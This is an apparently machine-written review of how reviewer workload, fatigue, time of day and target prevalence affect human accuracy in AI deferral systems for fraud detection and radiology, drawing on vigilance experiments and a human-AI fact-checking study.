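# Workload, fatigue and limited reviewer capacity in systems that defer decisions to people

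## How deferral systems use limited human attention

In a deferral system, an AI decides some cases and passes the others to people. The deferral policy is the rule for choosing which cases to pass on, and the reviewer is the person who decides a deferred case. Banks, hospitals and online platforms use these systems because they have far more cases than their staff can review, and because a person can sometimes catch a mistake the AI would make.

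*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes the usual sequence for handling payments at a bank. A model scores each incoming payment for fraud risk, the bank applies its own rules to the score, and suspicious payments become alerts. The bank can settle some alerts automatically by contacting the customer. Fraud analysts handle the alerts that get no answer and the payments that are not eligible for automatic handling. These cases are hard almost by definition, because fraudulent and legitimate payments look much more alike among alerts than among payments in general.

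In a radiology department the cases are scans, and the software either sorts the worklist or takes scans off it. Breast screening is the clearest example of the second use. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software, around 97 percent of mammograms are normal. Vara announced on 2 September 2026 that it had European certification for software that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them (TechRepublic, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*, 2026). At least one radiologist still reads every examination that the software does not class as clearly normal (AuntMinnieEurope, *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*). Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt this straight away.

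### The standard rule

Most research on deferral starts from a rule that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived along with a way to train models to follow it. Write $x$ for what the AI can see of a case, $Y$ for the correct answer and $M$ for the reviewer's answer. The policy that makes the fewest errors on average defers the case when

$$P(M = Y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_y P(Y = y \mid x).$$

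The left side is the chance that the reviewer is right about a case that looks like $x$, and the right side is the chance that the AI's most probable answer is right.

In this invented example, a system defers a payment to a fraud analyst when the analyst is more likely than the AI to be right. The AI puts the chance of fraud in a supermarket purchase at 2 percent, so it would be right 98 percent of the time by calling such purchases legitimate. Analysts are right about them 95 percent of the time, so the AI decides. For a transfer to a new account, the AI puts the chance of fraud at 40 percent. Its best answer would be right only 60 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for an analyst, so the system defers. A third payment, a transfer with a 30 percent chance of fraud, may be a scam in which the customer authorised the payment, which would leave few signs of fraud on the analyst's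 screen. The AI would be right 70 percent of the time and the analyst 65 percent, so the AI decides even though its prediction is uncertain.

The rule treats that scam payment differently from an older method, rejection learning, which defers whenever the AI's own confidence is low, regardless of how well the reviewer would do. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that most deferral methods also count every error the same, although a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked payment rarely cost the same. The rule can account for this by comparing the expected cost of the AI's decision with that of the reviewer's. If a missed fraud costs ten units and a wrongly blocked payment costs one, clearing the possible scam costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average, and blocking it costs 0.7. The AI should therefore block it,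 and an analyst is worth consulting only if her errors would cost less than 0.7 on average.

With or without costs, the formula treats the reviewer's accuracy on a given case as fixed. Under this fixed-accuracy assumption, an analyst who has an 80 percent chance of judging the new-account transfer correctly at nine in the morning has the same chance after two hundred alerts. If her chance had fallen to 55 percent by then, the same inequality, given that figure, would have left the transfer with the AI.

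### Coverage, capacity and overload

Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides alone. If the system defers $D$ of $T$ cases, coverage is $1 - D/T$. Capacity is the number of cases that reviewers are able or allowed to handle in a given period. Because coverage is a share and capacity is a count, a coverage that suits a quiet day can give reviewers too many cases on a busy one. At 99 percent coverage, the system defers 200 cases when there are 20,000 payments and 600 when there are 60,000.

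The standard rule does not account for capacity. Alves and colleagues observe that if one analyst beat the AI and all her colleagues on every kind of case, the best assignment in theory would send her every case. Some systems avoid this with a cap. The card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day, however many payments look suspicious.

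*PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud on instant payments, illustrates how a review team can become overloaded. A review takes a median of six minutes and, under the simulator's assumed distribution, an average of a little over seven. The standard stream of alerts would keep five analysts constantly busy, and the baseline team has six. In one scenario, the team shrinks to three while the alerts keep coming. Three analysts can do at most three fifths of that work, so unless they speed up, the remaining cases must wait or be dropped.

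Delaying a review does little harm only if the review will still be useful later. Payment alerts need a quick review, and *PixSim* counts an alert as expired once its window has passed. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study the same problem for social media posts, with review capacity that varies over time. In their model, the delay results from which posts the algorithm sends to people and in what order.

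To keep up without a backlog, the three analysts would have to cut their average review from about seven minutes to a little over four. In the simulator, however, analysts work at the same pace whatever the backlog. Whether there are three of them or six, they refuse 85 percent of fraudulent payments from hijacked accounts and 55 percent of those from social engineering. *PixSim* states that these numbers are assumptions and that every capacity result depends on them. Because pace and accuracy are fixed, overload in the simulator can do harm only by keeping analysts from reading alerts in time, not by making their reviews less accurate.

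When a system raises far more cases than people can review, some have to be dropped. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares two detectors in a hypothetical national scenario. A trained model raises about 255 alerts a day, enough work for 12 to 14 full-time analysts at roughly 20 alerts each, while a conventional set of rules raises about 533,000. No team could read that many, so analysts would have to sample them arbitrarily, and the cases they investigated would be a biased selection.

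### Sensitivity, specificity and the decision threshold

Whether hurried or tired reviewers get worse depends on what one counts. Sensitivity is the share of true positives (real frauds, real cancers) that a reviewer catches, and specificity is the share of true negatives that she clears. Prevalence is the share of cases in the queue that are true positives. Overall accuracy mixes all of them:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times \text{specificity}.$$

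Reviewers with the same accuracy can therefore make very different errors. In the earlier example of the possible scam, 30 percent of such payments are frauds and the analyst is right 65 percent of the time. One analyst with that accuracy might catch every fraud and wrongly block half of the honest payments, at an average cost of 0.35 units. Another might catch 30 percent of the frauds and block one honest payment in five, at an average cost of 2.24 units. The system should defer to the first analyst but not to the second.

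The difference between two reviewers is often their decision threshold, which is how much evidence they need before calling a case positive. A reviewer who raises her threshold misses more positive cases and correctly clears more negative ones, even if she can tell the two apart as well as before.

Something like this happens in practice. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings of screening mammograms in Norway by their position in a batch, a run of readings with no break of 15 minutes or more. The figures below are from their statistical model, which adjusts for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. The last column is the sum of the radiologists’ true positive and true negative rates.

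| Position in batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |

Radiologists' overall accuracy rises as they work through a batch of mammograms, but they catch a smaller share of the cancers. Accuracy rises because fewer than five readings in a thousand involve a cancer, so the gain in specificity outweighs the loss in sensitivity. For the same reason, a radiologist who called every mammogram normal would be more than 99 percent accurate. The radiologists seem to be raising their threshold for flagging a mammogram more than losing skill. However, the study is observational, and its sensitivity measure covers only cancers that screening found, so a missed cancer counts only if the other radiologist flagged it.

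### Four things that people call fatigue

"Fatigue", the obvious word for why reviewers do worse late in a shift, covers at least four conditions that can vary separately, including time of day, time on task and workload. For example, an analyst who opens her first alert at eleven at night is working late but has spent no time on task. A colleague who has worked through a slow morning has been on task for hours, but with a low workload.

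*Load per hour* is the number of cases a reviewer gets in each hour, and it works mainly through the time she can spend on each. A higher load need not hurt if there was slack to begin with. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* looked at the first opinions that radiographers, the staff who take the images, give on them. The average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next, while overall accuracy did not differ significantly between shifts. (Overall accuracy was a blunt measure here too. It ranged from 79.2 to 93.8 percent across the hours of the day, and sensitivity from 53.9 to 100 percent.)

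*Time on task* is how long, or for how many cases, a reviewer has worked without a break. As it increases, her attention may lapse and she may miss a sign of fraud that is on the screen. Psychologists call the resulting fall in detection the vigilance decrement, a term that goes back to studies of radar operators (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019, *Fatigue in radiology*). Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014, *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*) use the term more broadly, for a fall in sensitivity or a rise in specificity, which includes cases where the reviewer has only changed her threshold for flagging a case. The effect of time on task is also hard to separate from that of time per case. The Norwegian radiologists took a median of 35 seconds over the tenth mammogram in a batch and 23 over the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues estimate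 that reading time accounted for 17 percent of the link between position in the batch and true positives.

*The hour of the day or shift* matters through sleepiness and the body's daily rhythm, whatever a person has been doing. In *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020) tested radiologists on sets in which a third of the cases were malignant. Specificity was about 83 percent between eight and ten in the morning, 72 percent between ten and noon, and 81 percent in mid-afternoon. Lesion sensitivity did not change significantly. Steadily increasing fatigue would not explain the afternoon recovery unless the lunch break relieved it. The hour may also shift the threshold for calling a case suspicious. In *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists gave slightly more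 suspicious scores later in the day across 35,004 prostate scans. The increase was tiny, at 0.005 points an hour on a five-point scale, and a different mix of patients in the afternoon could produce it.

*Queue composition* is the mix and order of cases, including how many are true positives and how hard they are. Radiologists who read sets with few abnormal cases tend to catch a smaller share of them, probably because they come to expect nothing. A deferral policy changes this mix. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a retrospective Norwegian study in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening found. Suppose a filter removed 70 percent of 10,000 examinations and, with them, 2.7 percent of the 56 cancers in the full set. Radiologists would read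 the remaining 3,000 examinations, which would include about 54 cancers, so prevalence would rise from 0.56 to 1.8 percent. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expect the remaining cases in such a queue to be harder and perhaps more tiring, but they also expect the higher prevalence to raise sensitivity.

Workload and fatigue usually change together in real workplaces. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, counted how often senior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital made clinically meaningful corrections to their juniors' emergency reports. The seniors corrected 22.9 percent of reports between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., and 19.0 percent between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. The workload also fell, from 30.1 reports an hour to 10.3, so the lower correction rate doesn't show that people read scans better late at night. The seniors were on night duty too, so some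 of the drop may be errors they missed.

### Changes from the clock and changes from the policy

Designers of a deferral policy can usefully separate changes in reviewers' accuracy by cause. Time-dependent changes follow the time of day or how far into a session the reviewer is, whatever the policy defers. Load-dependent changes result from how many cases the policy defers, or which ones.

Two recent models have one kind each. In Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the reviewer's chance of being right carries an index $t$ for the position in the sequence, and $t$ moves on by one with every case, even if the AI handles it. The standard rule survives almost untouched: compare the AI's chance of being right with the reviewer's chance at time $t$. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace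 the clock with a workload counter $\rho$, on which the reviewer's accuracy depends:

$$\rho_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \rho_t + 1 & \text{if the system defers case } t \\ \rho_t & \text{if the AI decides it.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an AI has an 85 percent chance of being right on the hundredth case. One policy has deferred 20 of the first 99 cases to a reviewer, and another has deferred 60. If the reviewer's accuracy depends only on time elapsed, it is the same under both policies, and the earlier deferrals don't affect whether to defer now. If it depends on the number of cases reviewed, the reviewer might be right 90 percent of the time after 20 cases and 80 percent after 60. The first policy should then defer the hundredth case, but the second should not, because its earlier deferrals have brought the reviewer's accuracy below the AI's. In this situation, each deferral lowers accuracy on all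 other deferred cases, and the standard rule does not account for that loss.

Of the four conditions, the hour of the day does not depend on the deferral policy, but load per hour and queue composition do once staffing is fixed. Time on task may or may not depend on the policy. An analyst who stays at her screen until five regardless of the queue will tire at least partly from the hours spent there, while one who can take a break whenever the queue is empty will tire according to how much the system sends her.

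A fall in reviewers' accuracy over a shift doesn't by itself justify deferring fewer cases, because accuracy might have fallen just as much with half the cases. The open question is whether accuracy depends on the number and kind of cases reviewers are given, by enough that a deferral policy should account for its own effect on accuracy.

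## Laboratory experiments on long sessions, time pressure and rare targets

In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of cases, their mix or the time of day while holding the other two constant, which is rarely possible in a workplace. But laboratory tasks are usually simpler than judging a suspicious payment, and the sessions are much shorter than a work shift.

### Watching for rare signals

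During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. In his clock test, published in 1948, volunteers watched a hand move around a dial in regular steps and reported each double step. Just over half a percent of the steps were double, according to PsyToolkit, an online library of psychology experiments. Cancer is about as rare among screening mammograms. Volunteers missed far more signals after the first half hour, and their performance did not recover during the two-hour session.

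Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of vigilance experiments. They present results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared each hour. In one, detection fell from roughly 85 to 75 percent as the session went on, and in the other two it fell from around 70 percent to a little over 50.

Mackworth also tried several remedies. A half-hour break after the first half hour returned performance to its starting level, and a telephone call in the middle of the session or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, even 30-second interruptions every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

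A fraud analyst's work differs from the clock test in two ways that should help her. An alert stays on the screen until she closes it, whereas a brief lapse is enough to miss the clock's double step. She also has to record a decision on every alert, while Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do but watch for most of the session. Because the clock hand moved at a constant rate, the test can't separate the effect of elapsed time on accuracy from the effect of the number of cases seen.

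### Thresholds, discrimination and lapses

People may detect fewer signals late in a session because they have raised their decision threshold, because they have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or because their minds are elsewhere. Psychologists measure the second of these, discrimination, with a quantity called $d'$. It is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average evidence from non-signals, in standard deviations. (They often call it "sensitivity", which here means only the share of true positives that a reviewer catches.)

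A bank that defers cases to analysts could correct a raised threshold by telling them to flag more cases. But if the analysts have become worse at telling which cases should be flagged, flagging more only reduces misses by adding false alarms.

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether people become more reluctant to report signals over time or less able to tell them from noise. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in $d'$, the measure of discrimination. In 1977, Swets reported from some 30 further studies that the threshold for reporting a signal rose consistently, while $d'$ fell only sometimes, by about 20 percent. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that discrimination declined in most of them.

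Part of the disagreement is about pace, which a deferral policy can change. In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman played sounds to volunteers either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some volunteers listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a standard in memory. Detections and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would with a rising threshold. Discrimination fell only in the group that had to compare tones from memory at the fast pace.

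The same task over the same number of minutes harmed performance more at twice the pace, which looks like an effect of load. But this pattern doesn't hold for every task. See and colleagues estimated that a faster pace greatly increased the loss of discrimination in two of their four types of task, from almost nothing to a moderate or large effect. In the other two, a faster pace went with a slightly smaller loss.

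Critics also doubt that many of these losses were real. People in vigilance experiments rarely raise false alarms, so when they become more cautious, the false-alarm rate can fall only slightly. Detections drop while false alarms appear unchanged, and the usual formula then gives a lower $d'$ even if people discriminate as well as before.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, avoided this problem by varying the strength of the signal. A psychometric curve plots how often a person answers "yes" against the strength of the evidence. It is normally S-shaped, and each cause of missed signals changes it differently. A higher threshold for answering "yes" moves the whole curve to the right, because the person needs stronger evidence. Poorer discrimination makes the curve less steep. Lapses of attention lower its top below 100 percent,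 since a person who isn't looking can miss even an obvious signal.

McCarley and Yamani compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task and found changes in thresholds, lapse rates and discrimination. Later work supports the first two changes more firmly than the third. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022) reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and found that thresholds and lapse rates changed but discrimination did not. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because McCarley and Yamani's volunteers had to hold a standard in memory, and that memory may have faded. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributed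 most of the decline to thresholds and lapses.

### A simulated security queue

Most of these tasks involve sights and sounds, whereas a fraud analyst reads and weighs figures. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task closer to the analyst's work in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They asked online volunteers to imagine monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, each representing one server's activity. The numbers averaged 490 in normal traffic and 510 during an attack, but they varied enough that no single number could reliably distinguish the two. One screen in five showed an attack. The session lasted 12 minutes, and the analysis covers 180 people.

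Gyles and colleagues fitted this model to each person's answers in the first and last four minutes:

$$P(\text{yes}) = (1-\varphi)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{R-\kappa}{\tau}\right) + \varphi\,\pi.$$

Here $R$ is the average of the four numbers, $\kappa$ is the person's threshold and $\tau$ is the typical error in her estimate of the average. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the distance between evidence and threshold into a probability. With probability $\varphi$ her attention lapses, and she then guesses "yes" with probability $\pi$, whatever is on the screen.

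Overall performance barely changed. Volunteers caught about one percentage point fewer attacks in the last block than in the first, and the plausible range for the difference included zero. Their lapse rate rose from about 5 to 7 percent, and they became less likely to guess "yes" during a lapse (from 70 to 56 percent). Their threshold stayed the same, but their estimates became more precise, presumably through practice, which offset some of the harm from lapses.

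The lapses would matter most in cases that should be easy. In the model, a person misses even an unmistakable attack whenever her attention lapses and she guesses "no", so the miss rate for such attacks is $\varphi(1-\pi)$. With the average values above, this rate doubles from 1.5 to 3 percent. A bank that looked only at its analysts' overall accuracy could easily overlook this increase.

In an earlier experiment, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023) used the same share of signals in a visual task and found a clear decline (*Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*). Performance may therefore decline less when people judge numbers than when they look for small visual differences. Even so, 12 minutes at 40 screens a minute is a poor approximation of a day of six-minute fraud reviews.

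### Why attention fails

The experiments show more clearly how performance declines than why. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still call the cause a central open question.

According to some theories, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. According to underload theories, the task is so monotonous that attention drifts. Other theories hold that capacity stays constant, but people lose control over it or choose to use it for their own thoughts. Lapses are consistent with all of these theories, since people can stop looking because of either exhaustion or boredom.

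These theories have different implications for a deferral policy. If reviewing drains a limited resource, deferring fewer cases should protect accuracy on the rest. If monotony causes the decline, the choice of cases to remove matters more than the number. Removing obviously legitimate payments might keep an analyst more engaged, but an analyst who has to wait for rare alerts is in much the same position as Mackworth's participants.

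### Radiologists reading test sets

Test-set experiments in radiology fall between the clock test and clinical practice, because qualified readers judge real images for which the researchers already know the answer. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, note that such experiments had shown something like a vigilance decrement before anyone looked for one in breast screening practice.

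Cowley and Gale (1997) reported that recall, the decision to send a woman for further tests, fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings of mammograms. This is a large fall, but recall alone doesn't show whether readers needed stronger evidence to recall a woman or became worse at telling abnormal mammograms from normal ones.

Krupinski and colleagues (2010), in *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, had 40 radiologists and trainees read 60 bone X-rays, half of them with fractures, before and after a day of clinical reading. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with a fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A reader cannot change this measure just by becoming more cautious. The average fell from 0.885 before the workday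 to 0.852 after it, which means readers would put about three more out of 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

This is better evidence of impaired judgment than a drop in recall would be, and a day of image reading resembles working through a busy worklist. However, by the late session the readers had been awake for many hours and had also read many images. The researchers would have needed a comparison day with the same hours and fewer scans to separate the two effects.

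Time of day alone may have a substantial effect on readers' performance. Alshabibi and colleagues found that specificity among their 197 readers dipped in the late morning, resulting in about 11 more false alarms for every 100 normal cases.

### Less time for each case

Experiments that set the pace test load more directly than those that only extend the session. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists reported some scans at their normal speed and others twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed.

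Halving the reading time raised the rate of major misses from 10 to 27 percent. That is an average of just over three percentage points for each tenth cut from the reading time, although the first tenth probably adds fewer than the last. The study had only five radiologists, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The pace was also extreme. The three analysts in the fraud simulation would have to cut their average review time by about 40 percent to keep up, and a smaller cut might cause few extra misses.

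People who choose to work faster do not necessarily become less accurate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026), 2,000 people judged whether factual statements were true, with no deadline. Each person worked under several policies in random order. When the policy that showed the AI's score for every statement came first, people took 57.8 seconds a statement and were 72.1 percent accurate. Averaged over all positions in the order, they took 44.6 seconds under this policy, almost a quarter less, and were 72.3 percent accurate. They had probably become quicker at using the screen and the search engine.

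A deadline can also change how people use an AI's advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kind was most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who did not. A hurried reviewer who sees the AI's score may copy it to save time. This would be a particular problem in a deferral system, because it sends her cases that the AI is likely to get wrong.

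### Rare positives

Reviewers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

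Some of it is what one would expect from a sensible person. To make as few costly errors as possible, a reviewer who has seen evidence $e$ should call a case positive when

$$\frac{P(e \mid \text{positive})}{P(e \mid \text{negative})} \;\geq\; \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}},$$

where $p$ is the prevalence. If both errors cost the same, the evidence must favour "positive" by 1 to 1 at a prevalence of 50 percent, by 9 to 1 at 10 percent, and by 99 to 1 at 1 percent.

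A hypothetical reviewer whose discrimination is always $d' = 2$, and who follows this rule while treating misses and false alarms as equally bad, catches 84 percent of positives when half the queue is positive. At a prevalence of 10 percent she catches only 46 percent, although she can tell the cases apart just as well, and her false-alarm rate falls from 16 to about 2 percent. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should still catch about 85 percent of positives at that prevalence. The prevalence effect does harm when reviewers adjust to how rare positives are without giving enough weight to how bad a miss is.

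An experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), which Klein and Feltmate review, shows that the threshold for reporting a target can shift. Volunteers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger than the rest. As the share of targets rose from 2 to 36 percent, volunteers reported more of the targets but also raised more false alarms. They made fewer of both kinds of report as the session went on, particularly when targets were scarce, but $d'$ did not change over time. In such a task, rare targets and long sessions both make a reviewer less likely to flag an item.

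Rare targets also change when people stop searching. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, varied prevalence up and down over 1,000 simulated bags. When threats were rare, people demanded more evidence before calling an object a threat and took less time to declare a bag clear. Their ability to tell threats from harmless objects stayed the same. Telling a reviewer to flag more of what she sees would only partly correct the problem, because if she stops early she may never look at the part of the scan that contains the tumour.

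Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that prevalence hardly changed. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, half of them positive, they missed 12 percent. Prevalence may not account for the whole difference, because the low-prevalence readings took place in a working clinic, with interruptions and real patients waiting.

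An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003), *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, found that varying prevalence from 2 to 28 percent had no significant effect on the performance of 14 readers of chest images. But the study measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold at which a reader calls an image abnormal. The result therefore doesn't rule out that radiologists miss more disease when it is rare, even if they discriminate equally well at every prevalence.

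This is the clearest laboratory example of reviewers' accuracy depending on which cases a deferral policy sends them. In the earlier breast-screening example, the filter more than tripled prevalence. If the consequences of each decision stay the same, a reader who adjusts fully would require less than a third as much evidence to recall a woman. She should catch more of the cancers she sees but also recall more healthy women. The formula doesn't predict how far or how quickly real readers adjust.

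### Inserting known positives

If reviewers miss positives because they rarely see any, a manager can add some to the queue. Airport security software already does this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, tested 125 new screeners on simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5 percent of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the next block, half of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners learned after each one whether they had been right. In the last block, threats were rare again. The screeners found more threats in this block than in the first three, and they needed less evidence to report one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequent threats from that of feedback,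 and practice may have helped too.

Inserted cases take up reviewers' time. Suppose a queue of 1,000 cases contains 10 true positives. A manager would have to add 100 known positives to raise prevalence from 1 to 10 percent, making the queue 10 percent longer. A short burst of positives, like the one the screeners had, would take less time if its effect lasts. Where staff are already hurrying, inserting cases helps only if the higher prevalence improves their reviews more than having less time per case harms them.

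### Five deferral policies in one experiment

Agarwal and colleagues let an AI choose the cases in their fact-checking experiment, which none of the experiments on attention or prevalence did. They used the experiment to test whether one measurement of human accuracy could predict how well different policies would work.

Agarwal and colleagues base their method on a function $V(x)$, the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI score of $x$. The score is the probability that the statement is true, and they calibrated it so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements with a score of 0.7 were true. Under the standard deferral rule, the AI should decide a case alone when its chance of being right, $\max(x, 1-x)$, is higher than $V(x)$.

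The crucial assumption is that $V$ depends only on $x$. A person who sees a score of 0.6 must be equally accurate whether the policy defers every statement or only the difficult ones. People can still be overconfident, or make less effort when the AI seems sure, as long as they respond the same way to the same score under every policy.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages, with scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o. People could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They were right 73.5 percent of the time and the AI alone was right 73.3 percent of the time, but they were right on different statements. People were more accurate than the AI when its score was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI.

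Agarwal and colleagues then used $V$ to predict the accuracy of five policies and tested them on 2,000 new people. The figures cover all statements, including those the AI decided.

| What the AI decides alone | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with confident scores | The exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Statements with confident scores | Only the share of deferred statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
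| Nothing | The exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Nothing | One of three scores (low, middle, high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Nothing | Only the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the observed result. The largest error was for people who got no individual scores. They did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people. This suggests that deferred statements are slightly harder than the rest, which is a concern for deferral queues, but the difference was small in this task.

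This is good evidence that $V$ stays fairly stable when the AI reveals more or less about its score, but weaker evidence about the effect of choosing which cases people see. Under the best policy, people decided only about 45 percent of the statements, so if their accuracy on those had been two points lower than predicted, the whole system's accuracy would have dropped by less than one point.

The experiment held workload constant. In the second stage everyone judged 40 statements, eight under each policy, whatever share of statements the policy would have deferred in practice. With 10,000 incoming statements, the best policy would send people about 4,500, and the policies without automation would send them all 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues' registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), set ten statements per policy, but they cut this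 to eight when they added a fifth policy so that the session would not get longer. They also randomised the order of the policies to keep fatigue from distorting the comparison. Fixing the number of statements was the right choice for comparing what people see, but it removes the effect of differing workloads, which would worry a manager with a fixed team.

Each person had 30 statements in the first stage and 40 in the second. With exact scores on screen and no automation, people in the second stage were 1.2 points less accurate and about two seconds faster per statement. Agarwal and colleagues mention the longer session as one explanation for the speed. But the second group also switched between five versions of the AI's help, and assignment to the stages wasn't random. Within each stage, accuracy changed little from the early statements to the late ones. The median session in the first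 stage lasted 44 minutes, including training, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of how people perform in the sixth hour of a shift.

### Beliefs about the deferred cases

One calculation in the paper is relevant to queue composition. Suppose the AI may label statements true by itself but must leave every other statement to people, without showing them its score. The best such policy lets the AI decide whenever its score is above 0.58. A designer could predict people's accuracy on the remaining statements by assuming they would judge those statements as accurately as they did when they judged everything without help. This fixed-accuracy assumption gives 61.2 percent, while Agarwal and colleagues' method gives 65.3 percent.

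The difference comes from what people believe about the queue. About 65 percent of all statements in the database were true, so a person who judges the full set without help has reason to lean towards "true". Once the AI has removed most of the true statements, that habit causes errors. If she knows how the mix has changed, she can lean towards "false" instead. In this example, the policy's effect on her beliefs raises her accuracy by four points, and a designer who ignored it would defer too few statements to people.

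Agarwal and colleagues did not test this policy, so the four points are a prediction. The prediction also depends on people learning the new mix. In the experiment, an on-screen message gave them the share of true statements. An analyst whose bank changes its filter without telling her would have to infer the new mix from her cases, and if she seldom learns how past cases turned out, she may keep using the old threshold.

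### When the AI improves

Better models can reduce both the work deferred to people and the accuracy gained from it. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, with web access. They kept the human accuracy curve from 2024 and replaced only the AI's scores. The newer model judged 86.4 percent of the statements correctly by itself. (They checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous.) The best policy would defer 13.9 percent of statements, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-4o. Deferral would add 0.4 percentage points to the system's accuracy, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o.

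Most of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol would defer lie near the edge of the range where people do better than the model, so the human advantage on each is small. The average advantage, calculated by dividing the gain from deferring by the share of statements deferred, is about five percentage points with GPT-4o and about three with GPT-5.6 Sol. If tiredness, haste or a misplaced threshold lowered people's accuracy on deferred statements by three points, deferring would no longer improve on GPT-5.6 Sol working alone.

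## Radiologists at work: volume, hour of the shift and reading order

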